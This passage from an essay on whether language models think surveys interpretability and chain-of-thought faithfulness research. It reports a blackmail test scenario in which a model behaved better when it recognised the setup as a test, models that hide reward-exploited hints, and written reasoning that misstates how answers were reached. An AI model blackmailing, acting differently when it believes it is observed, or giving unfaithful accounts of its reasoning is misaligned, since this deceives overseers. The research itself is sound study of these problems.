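Exchanging the unstated step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than exchanging the answer, so the model seems to use the step before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the exchange works only because the state for "ant" already contains some "6". The results were weaker when the researchers applied the same exchange to different questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange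 produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original word was only weakly present.

The lens is designed to find states that lead to words, so changing those states should change the model's output. It is more surprising that they also matter for steps the model does not write out. To check that this result wasn't an effect of their method, the researchers identified states for various ideas without the lens, by averaging over texts about each idea. They then divided each state into a part that the lens could express in a few words and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately.

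| What Gurnee and colleagues exchanged | Substitute among the five likeliest words when the model had to name what it was thinking of | Matching answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The states the lens gives for the words | 88% | 60% |
| The part the lens could express | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the expressible part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The expressible part made up only about 6 to 15 per cent of each state, by a statistical measure, but it had most of the effect. This will interest an expressivist because the content the model uses to work out an answer is mostly content it is ready to say. But the researchers tested only ideas with one-token names, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model also uses ideas without such names.

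### Information that is present but not used

In another experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model and asked which language the passage was in, its answer was French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer was Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still produced fluent Spanish.

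So a state can carry the same information on two occasions without the model using it on both. The model must keep writing in Spanish by using other information, which is not in the part that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with line length. When the model only had to break its lines in the right place, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the state for one number with the state for another had no effect. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

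The researchers also removed the ten strongest words from the model's states across a range of layers. The model still wrote fluently, judged whether a review was positive and answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. At the highest setting, it got almost none of the two-step questions right and did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at translating and writing sonnets. The researchers conclude that the model uses these states for flexible reasoning but not for what it does automatically. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need these states, and that "automatic" partly means that the model can still do the task after the removal. Without these results, it would be odd to call translation less automatic than a multiple-choice test.

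### Can a model report its own internal states?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Some of its features estimated that the sum was about 92, while others represented that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but the features hadn't used it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in some other way.

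People make similar mistakes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare the case to an experiment in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen.

Models are better at reporting what is in a state than how they reached an answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have put a thought into its internal states, and asked what it detected. While it read the question, they added the state for a word such as "lightning". In most trials, the model named the right word. It did so only at the point in its answer where it had to name something, so the added state did not simply force the model to output the word.

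The model also named a word when nobody had added anything to its states. The researchers began its answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, and the model continued with "elephant". According to the lens, "elephant" had already been prominent while the model was reading the question. The test therefore shows that a model can name a word that is prominent in its states, but not that it can tell whether someone else put it there.

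The researchers also found possible signs that a model keeps track of its own states. They told it not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. Words for the forbidden thing appeared in the lens anyway, and so did words beginning with "fail", in 93 per cent of trials. Before the model was trained as an assistant, these words appeared in only 17 per cent. The researchers call this interpretation tentative, because the instruction itself might have produced the words whether or not the model had failed to follow it.

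Reports of experience are harder to assess. When a model describes its stream of consciousness, words such as "thinking" and "feeling" are prominent in the lens, and removing the strongest words makes the description detached and mechanical. But the same thing happens when the model describes a person opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. These states seem to help the model write about anyone's experience, so the result doesn't show that the model describes its own experience correctly, or that it has any.

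### Replications and doubts

Neel Nanda, who leads research of this kind at Google DeepMind, reports in the same comments that he has replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also works through a small example on an open model. The findings are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Anthropic's models, although the detailed numbers still come from Anthropic's researchers, who included no model newer than Opus 4.6.

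Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but he considers another explanation of the two-step answers. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, and reach Paris without first identifying France. Swapping out the state that represents France would then work about as well as swapping out the one that represents Paris. Swapping out the France state worked better in the relevant layers of Sonnet 4.5, which counts against this explanation, but the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the questions he tried with Qwen.

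He is also cautious about the claim that models think in English. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English word "big" as well as the Chinese one. But English words might get higher scores just because they are more common.

Nanda also has doubts about experiments in which a model writes at length. In a fictional scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone, Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model's internal states. Before the removal, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. Afterwards, it did so in 13. They infer that it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the scenario as a test. Nanda points out that removing these words may simply stop the model from writing them, and that what it writes affects what it does next. He thinks the removal probably still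 has some effect apart from changing what the model writes, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens also has limits. It produces little that can be interpreted in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether there is anything there to find. Some of its lists make no sense to them. It can show an idea only as single tokens, so "prompt injection", the name for instructions someone has hidden in a text, shows up as two separate words.

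For the dispute about thought, the lens's most important limit is that it produces only a list of words. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the state represents that spiders have eight legs or only that these three things are relevant. Herder's early account of language had the same difficulty. The researchers think a model's states may well also represent how such things are related. To test this, they could look for a difference between the states for "The wolf is chasing the sheep" and "The sheep is chasing the wolf", swap it, and ask the model which animal is in danger.

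## Whether a model's written reasoning is its thinking or a report of it

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If someone asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, a model may write that the third side is 13 cm, and then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. A student might write the same lines because she could not keep the 13 in her head while she added, or because she saw the answer at once and wanted to show her teacher the working. Similarly, part of a model's computation may happen in its written reasoning, or the writing may report a computation that finishes inside the network.

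Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was a false report. The model gave this account after the answer, so the account could not have helped produce the answer. Reasoning written before the answer might help. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for such reasoning to explain an answer faithfully. The answer must depend on the written steps, so that changing a step can change the answer, and the text must mention every important cause of the answer. The paper adds that the reasoning should be sound, though a model that reasons badly could still report its bad reasoning correctly. Text that serves as a medium of thought has to meet only the first requirement. A shopkeeper can use a column of figures to work out the right total without recording why he gave the customer a discount.

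### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

The best argument that writing can be a medium for a model's thinking comes from mathematics. Most language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a computation needs more sequential steps than the layers can fit, the model can't finish it before producing the next token. But each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again.

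Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The final order depends on the sequence of the swaps, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find it. Doing the first two swaps the other way round would give C A B D E after two moves. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight swaps then take three rounds and 128 take seven. A model with more layers can therefore follow a longer series, but its number of layers is fixed, while the number of rounds keeps growing with the series. If the model writes down each new order, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the last order it wrote.

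Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove general results of this kind. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before answering. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing that many tokens. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that an idealised computer can solve within a given number of steps or a given amount of memory. Then

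TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Each token a transformer writes can do the work of one step of an ordinary computation. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the input, the model may gain a little, but Merrill and Sabharwal found no problem that this would help with. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that keeps track of five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, meaning those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

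The claim that a model needs to write in order to track the cups depends on an unproven assumption. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper with longer inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were the same, circuits of fixed depth could track the cups. Current work still relies on the assumption, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, places essentially all known results about transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

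The proofs also use a slightly idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist, which training may not find. Nor can we infer from a limit on sufficiently long inputs whether a particular model needs to write out its reasoning to answer a particular question.

### Erasing the working

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the limit on small transformers. Each move in their puzzle rearranged five objects in a way that an even number of swaps can produce. If each move had been a single swap, a model could have ruled out half of the 120 possible orders by noting whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Their moves allow only 60 orders and remove that shortcut, so a guess is right about 1.7 per cent of the time.

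Models that wrote down each intermediate result got every answer right in series of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this working with filler, random tokens or a template before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent. The extra tokens helped only if they contained the intermediate results, and writing down only some of those results did not help either. Models that wrote no working could follow about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. This is very strong evidence that written steps can do part of the computation, though these models only solved such puzzles.

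He and colleagues then tried ordinary mathematics problems on larger models. They replaced the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public, with filler, and its score on a set of problems from a 2024 American competition fell by 82 percentage points. On an easier set, the scores of four models fell by between 52 and 60 points. The drops show that these models relied on what they had written, but a model of that size might still be able to solve the problems without writing. Nobody knows how well one could in principle do. These models had also learned to write before answering, so an order to answer at once put them in an unfamiliar situation.

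Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but their order may still have been essential while the model was writing them. Once the reasoning is finished, some sentence usually states the answer, and the model only has to find it.

### Reasoning without words

The written steps only have to carry results forward, and a private code could do that as well as words. The mathematics therefore supports the view that writing is a medium, but not the expressivist claim that the medium must be a language.

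In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut that dispenses with tokens for part of the reasoning. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, it puts the model's last internal state back in, instead of a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

h(t) = F(x, e(1), …, e(t)), e(t+1) = g(h(t))

where x is the question, F is the network, h(t) is its internal state at step t, and g either leaves that state as it is or adjusts it before it becomes the next input e(t+1). After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words.

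One advantage of reasoning in internal states could be capacity. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that putting reasoning into words loses information, because a token is one choice from a fixed list. A choice from 130,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas an internal state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers and could represent several possible next steps at once. The model would then not have to commit to one step and find out later that it was wrong. But the extra capacity is useful only if the model learns to use it, and committing to one result can also help, as when someone writes "carry 1" to keep track.

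Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On school arithmetic problems, it got about 34 per cent right with wordless steps, 43 per cent with written reasoning and 17 per cent with neither. On logic puzzles with many dead ends, it got 97 per cent right with wordless steps and 78 per cent with written reasoning. In 2025, a method called CODI, which trains a model to compress its written reasoning into internal states, came close to matching written reasoning on the arithmetic problems in a model of the same size. These comparisons used small models, so they don't show how well wordless reasoning would work in the largest ones.

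It is also unclear how much the wordless steps contribute. *The Weight of Silence* argues, from a model that plays chess, that the changes training made to the model's weights matter more than the states it passes forward. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* warns against treating a recognisable pattern in these states as an explanation of what the model does, since a state can carry information that the model doesn't use. According to He and colleagues, a fixed number of wordless steps has the same limit as a fixed number of layers, so the model would need more and more steps to follow longer and longer series of swaps.

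An instrumentalist might still take Coconut as a model of thought that words merely convey. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, start from that view of human language and build a network that carries one summary of each sentence forward as it writes. In small experiments, GPT-2 needed 5 to 8 per cent more training text to match its performance. But both systems get their wordless states from training on language. This network learns its summaries by predicting words, and Coconut learns its wordless steps by gradually replacing written ones.

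### Answers that depend on an unmentioned hint

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can test whether the text mentions what led to the answer. The best-known test is by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it, and they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In a further experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

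Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of these cases, though the rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. They most often acknowledged hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79 per cent), and least often those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation (36 per cent).

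DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 75 per cent of the time in Young's test, almost twice its earlier rate. To explain the increase, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he counted more things as an acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. So there is no single figure for how often models report such influences, but they fail to report them in many cases in every version of the test.

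Some failures involve no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the facts about X and Y seems to lead the model to answer yes. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found further cases by altering questions and seeing what changed the answer. In some of them, the reasoning contained nothing false but left out an important part of the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

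### How incomplete reasoning can still affect the answer

Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it omits the real cause. Someone who wants a car because it is red may write a list of its advantages that never mentions the colour, and then buy the car because the list persuades her. The list is a poor report of her motives, but she might not have bought the car without it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, test for this by exchanging texts. They record the reasoning c that a model writes for a question x, and the reasoning c* that it writes for x*, the same question with a hint. They use cases in which c* does not appear to mention the hint. With p for the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, they compute two averages:

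direct effect = average of p(x*, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c*) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much the hint changes the model's answer when the written reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote with the hint. If this makes the hinted answer more probable, the hint must have influenced the answer through the written reasoning.

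Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of questions. A hint from a professor had an indirect effect in every model and on every set, and for one model this effect was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets. When a label attached to the question gave the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger, so the reasoning was closer to an excuse written afterwards. Part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the automatic judge used to detect mentions of the hint missed about two-thirds of them. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts without any of the hint's words and got the same results.

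They also suggest that many texts are incomplete rather than misleading. When they sampled the reasoning repeatedly under the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. This shows that the model can mention the hint, but a single mention in 16 attempts would not make its written reasoning a reliable report.

A written step can even be useful when it is false as a report of the model's thinking. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model had to solve a trigonometry problem and the question suggested that the answer was 4. The model's internal states showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find the intermediate value it needed, 0.8. It then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine, and continued to 4. The text misrepresents where 0.8 came from but still supplies the number that the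 final line requires.

### Easy questions and long calculations

Whether a model's written reasoning is its thinking or a report of it depends a good deal on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The researchers trained a small network to read the answer from the model's internal states, interrupted the model to make it answer, and asked another model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

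On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, usually had the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. They then improved at almost the same rate in DeepSeek-R1, while in GPT-OSS predictions from the text still lagged somewhat behind. Stopping as soon as the internal states indicated a confident answer shortened the text by up to 80 per cent on the general-knowledge questions and 30 per cent on the science ones, with similar accuracy. Much of what the models wrote about the easier questions was therefore for show. But the text changed course almost only in responses where the predicted answer also shifted a great deal, which suggests that these changes were seldom just for show.

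Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a model's correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, then answered wrongly 4 per cent of the time on school arithmetic problems, 22 per cent on general-knowledge questions and 41 per cent on harder reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration mattered much less than the task. Changing a number led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in multi-step arithmetic from the harder tasks as in the school problems.

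The low rate on school arithmetic doesn't show that the model reached its answers without using the written reasoning. The model still had the question and went on writing after the altered step, so it may have redone the sum in the new text. A high rate doesn't always mean that the question needed many steps, either. Among the general-knowledge subjects, altered steps led to wrong answers in 54 per cent of cases for "global facts" and 7.5 per cent for school psychology. Recalling a country's population doesn't take many steps, but a model that can't reliably recall the figure will probably use whatever figure is already in the text.

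Difficulty is therefore only a rough guide to which view fits. The report view fits questions that a model can answer by recall, or by a calculation short enough for one pass through its layers, even if it then writes a page of working. The medium view fits calculations in which each step depends on the one before and there are too many steps for one pass, such as following the cups through hundreds of swaps. Questions with a hint often fall between the two, since the text may help produce the answer but leave out why the model was heading there. A long piece of reasoning can also shift from medium to report partway through. In a competition problem, the model may need to write every line until it finds the answer, and the lines after that may only report it.

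## Whether a language-trained system thinks before or apart from its outputs

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an internal state for "spider" to work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, although it never wrote the word. If that state was a thought, the model had it before it produced its answer. But the model acquired the state by learning to predict text, so perhaps it could not have had the thought without language. Someone who grew up speaking English can also think of a spider before she says "eight", but this doesn't show whether she could have done so if she had never learned to speak.

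A model could therefore think before it produces a given output without thinking apart from language. If the model's state for spiders could only have come from training on text, language may have merely caused that state, or it may be part of what makes the state about spiders. To investigate this, researchers could disconnect the model's vocabulary and connect its internal states to a robot arm that sorts toy animals by their number of legs. If the state for spiders guided the arm correctly after a little practice, it would not depend on the model's ability to produce words, just as three men with aphasia could still do arithmetic after losing their grammar.

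No language model can show that a system could think without ever having had a language, but a network trained on something else might. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes Othello-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from its internal states, and when they edited those states to change a square, the network chose moves that were legal in the altered position. But later work suggests that it relies on many separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict, and there is no evidence that it tries out future moves. This makes it a weak candidate for a thinker, and the lists of moves it learned from are already a system of symbols.

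### Intentions behind the words

An instrumentalist who follows Grice looks for an intention behind a model's words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that there is none.

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models do not have such intentions.
3. So what they produce has no meaning.

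One argument that a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean uses the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she is talking about that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must settle which kind of bat she meant. On this view, the same is true of all words, since any sound could have meant something else and a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions. For example, someone who says there is something in the boot may be talking about footwear or about a car.

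Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require the elaborate intentions that made Grice's account hard to apply to children. In their example, Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, the animal and the equipment. She implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she speaks. They think language models fail even this test, because a model gives "bat" the same numbers for both the animal and the equipment. A model has also learned only to predict tokens, so any intention it had would be an intention to predict. And because it picks its words partly at random, it may give incompatible answers to the same question.

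The point about "bat" is true only of the numbers a model starts with, because its layers revise them to fit the context. Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring that a system only predicts tokens because its training rewarded prediction. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who reproduced, but most of our intentions are about other things. Some experiments come close to showing that a model meets the test for an implicit intention. When researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, the model named a different capital, so the content of the representation seems to explain the answer.

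The incompatible answers are a better reason to doubt that a model has an implicit intention, because someone who intends to say that a train leaves at nine doesn't usually say ten when asked again. Researchers could test for such an intention by having a model continue a story about a bat in a window. They could replace the model's internal state for the animal with its state for a cricket bat. If that made the characters look for a cricketer instead of a wildlife rescuer, however the story began, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have little reason left to deny that the model had an implicit intention.

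### Representations without a human mind

Other thought-first philosophers would examine the internal states before asking what the words mean. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation usually require that a state carry information the system uses and have the function of carrying it, which allows for mistakes. Training could supply this function much as evolution did for the frog. Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that training on people's preferences can do so, because it strengthens states that help a model give factually accurate answers.

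In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers look for generalised versions of attitudes such as belief and desire. These need not have every feature of the human ones, so his programme doesn't depend on whether models have minds like ours. He aims, among other things, to log a system's attitudes over time. By this standard, a model thinks before it answers if the log would contain an entry, such as that the animal is a spider, before the answer begins.

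Nobody can yet produce such a log. The best current methods give lists of words, and a single word such as "spider" is not something a model could believe. Millière and Buckner report that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four conditions for a belief-like state: it should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be readable in the same way across topics and guide what the model says. Levinstein and Herrmann tested methods that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The methods did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they had probably detected something else, such as whether a sentence was simple and positive. Finding a state that met all four conditions would greatly strengthen the case that models have something like beliefs.

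Even if a language model represents things before it produces an answer, it would be an awkward example for an instrumentalist. We can explain how a frog's state helps it catch flies without mentioning language. But if Mollo and Millière are right, a model's state represents spiders because it helped the model produce true sentences about spiders, and we can't explain that without saying what makes those sentences true. The state would come before any particular answer, but its content would depend on language.

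### Sentences that nobody meant

One reply to the argument from missing intentions is that a sentence can mean something even if nobody means anything by it. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means "the dog barks". A person who knows only which word is the noun and which is the verb can utter it and say something true. Dust that settled into the same shape by chance would contain no words, because grammar had no part in producing it. Green thinks language models are more like the ignorant speaker than the dust, since what they write is sensitive to grammar.

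In a related proposal, Jumbly Grindrod argued in 2024 that we should judge models' sentences by theories of how public words get their meaning, rather than theories of how mental states get theirs. A community has already given "Paris" its use, so a newcomer can use the name to refer to the city without having established her own connection to it. If Grindrod is right, a model's answer can be about Paris even if the model's internal states aren't about anything.

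Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word also takes an intention. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because the copier preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a model produces new sentences. They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model would learn the same weights from either set of texts, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning.

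That last argument seems to prove too much. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and knows nothing else about him. If she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false but still about Peano, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree. If everyone had used the name for another man, she would have been talking about that man, even though everything in her head might have been the same. What her word refers to therefore depends partly on her community, and the same might be true of a model's words.

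In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton adds a case in which the writer's intention matters little even among people. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" and leaves the note on a table, a passer-by can still learn about the weather from it. This counts against requiring Grice's full analysis. It counts less clearly against requiring the implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind, since the writer may still have had those.

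If public use is enough to give a model's words meaning, a true sentence from a model is no evidence of a thought behind it. But public use can't explain the meaning of names that models make up for things they have just created, such as the parts of a picture built from keyboard characters, because nobody has used those names before. Millière and Buckner report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who otherwise treat models rather like copying devices, explain these names by attributing intentions to the models.

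### Interpretation and a shared world

Lederman and Mahowald can do this because they consider an interpretationist view of the mind, which Lederman has also applied to models with Simon Goldstein. On this view, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives the most manageable explanation of what it does, whatever is going on inside it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar conclusion from the way we ordinarily talk. We say, literally, that a model answered our question. They argue that we can't make sense of answering without beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that the model answered are also reasons for attributing beliefs and intentions to it. One could object that we also say a cash machine refused our card, without thinking that it has beliefs or intentions.

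Interpretationism makes it fairly easy for a model to have thoughts. If a model defends a claim through a long conversation, drops it when someone refutes it and changes its plans accordingly, its behaviour would be hard to explain without attributing beliefs to it. The case for attributing beliefs would fail if a simpler explanation predicted the behaviour equally well, or if the model's answers varied so much with the wording of the prompts that no set of beliefs fitted them. But Davidson's example of the missile shows that even a useful explanation in terms of beliefs can be false.

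Davidson thought that being usefully explained in terms of beliefs isn't enough to make something a believer. It must also have the concept of belief, interpret what others say and share a world with them. Models do well on the first two. Millière and Buckner report that models have matched people on tests of understanding others' minds, though small changes to a problem can still make them fail. The third condition is harder for them to meet because, unlike Malcolm's dog, which has no language, they have no oak tree in front of them.

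In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson argued that someone who only exchanges text with a machine can't tell whether it means anything by its words, because she can't see how they are connected with things. Davidson's triangle consists of two speakers and an object they both respond to. If a woman types to a language model that there is a brown patch on her ceiling, she is responding to the patch, but the model seems to respond only to her sentence.

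Suppose instead that she sends a photograph. The model attributes the patch to a leak, and she replies that a lamp scorched the ceiling. It points out that the edge looks damp and requests a closer picture. Both are now responding to the patch, and each has a reason to think the other may be wrong about it. The objection that the model is responding only to an array of pixels would also apply to Davidson's dog, which was responding to vibrations in its ears. Davidson thought that a second creature settled which cause mattered.

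By Davidson's standard, a model that has only ever received text probably does not think. Whether a model that can see things and discuss them thinks is an open question, because it is unclear whether the model and the person it talks to can each know that the other has the same object in mind. It would be some evidence that they can if the model kept track of an object across several photographs and used what a speaker could see from where she stood to work out what she meant. Such a model might have thoughts, but by Davidson's argument it could not have them without language.

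### Commitments that nobody undertakes

Brandom's account may seem to suit language models because they have learned from an enormous number of claims and arguments. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, recommend it as a theory of what models' words mean. They think we can apply it without deciding whether models have minds, because it explains meaning by norms of inference. They reject theories that start from truth conditions partly because these would make models' words meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' words are meaningless, so intuition won't settle the matter.

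Ryan Simonelli goes further in "Sapience without Sentience" (2026). He holds that to have a concept is to master the inferential role of a word, and that a system could in principle do this by training on text alone. A model might then understand what it says without being conscious. It is plausible that text is enough for learning "if" and "uncle", but less so for "red", because a model trained only on text can't look at things and report their colours, as even Brandom's parrot can. But people blind from birth can't do this either, and they still have some idea what "red" means, since they know that scarlet things are red and not green.

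Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that following the rules for a word is not enough to mean something by it. An electronic switch that turns on only when both its inputs are on follows the same pattern as "and", but it doesn't mean anything. The rules are rules for "and" only if the sentences it joins can be true or false, and on their view a model's sentences can't be. Brandom could agree about the switch, since he thinks inferences give words their meaning only in a practice where people hold one another to what they say.

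Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, denies that models belong to such a practice. He thinks their outputs fit the patterns of good inference as a planet's motion fits an equation, without the models treating anything as correct. He also denies that a model asserts things on someone else's behalf, because usually nobody would answer for what it says. He concludes that models only simulate assertion. Similarly, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that models' outputs lead people to keep score, although the models don't keep score themselves.

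Sambrotta contrasts the correction that children receive with the training of models. Arai and Tsugawa describe a common method, in which people choose the better of two answers and a second network learns to score answers as they would. Its training minimises

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where x is the question, r is the score and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the loss is about 0.31, and if the scores are the other way round it is about 1.31. Developers then adjust the model to produce answers with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa see this as a way for a community's norms to enter the model. But the loss is the same whether people preferred an answer because it was true or because it was polite, whereas Tom's objection to Nora's claim about the mushrooms was specifically that it could not be true.

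This difference is less decisive than Sambrotta suggests. On Sellars's account, children also begin with responses that their parents reinforce, before they understand any norms. What matters is whether they later keep score themselves. Suppose a model tells a traveller that her train leaves at 9.10, and she shows it a timetable that says 8.50. The model withdraws its claim and its advice to have breakfast at the hotel, which depended on the later departure. Within this conversation, it seems to track what follows from what. The next day it may tell someone else 9.10, and nobody can hold it to its earlier admission. A woman with severe amnesia might do the same, but we would still say that she had asserted something each time.

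Leighton thinks models respond to norms but do not own them, which would mean treating their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account. That seems a fair description of the model with the timetable, but by Brandom's standard, responding to norms is not enough for belief. The verdict would change if models kept their commitments across conversations, challenged other people's right to make claims, and had internal states recording who had committed to what. Researchers could swap two speakers in those states and see whether the model then asked the wrong person for evidence.

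*From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (Frápolli and Wischin 2019) is an interview with Brandom from July 2018, before the first chatbots based on large language models. He saw no reason in principle why computers could not be concept users, and rejected Searle's view that intelligence without consciousness makes no sense. He thought the greatest obstacle was that new information can defeat a good inference. When we strike a match, we expect it to light without first checking whether it is wet or whether there is oxygen. Brandom thought it would be very hard to build a machine that ignored such possibilities until they became relevant, and he wasn't sure neural networks were suited to it. Current models handle many such cases in conversation, so this obstacle now looks smaller than the lack of lasting commitments.

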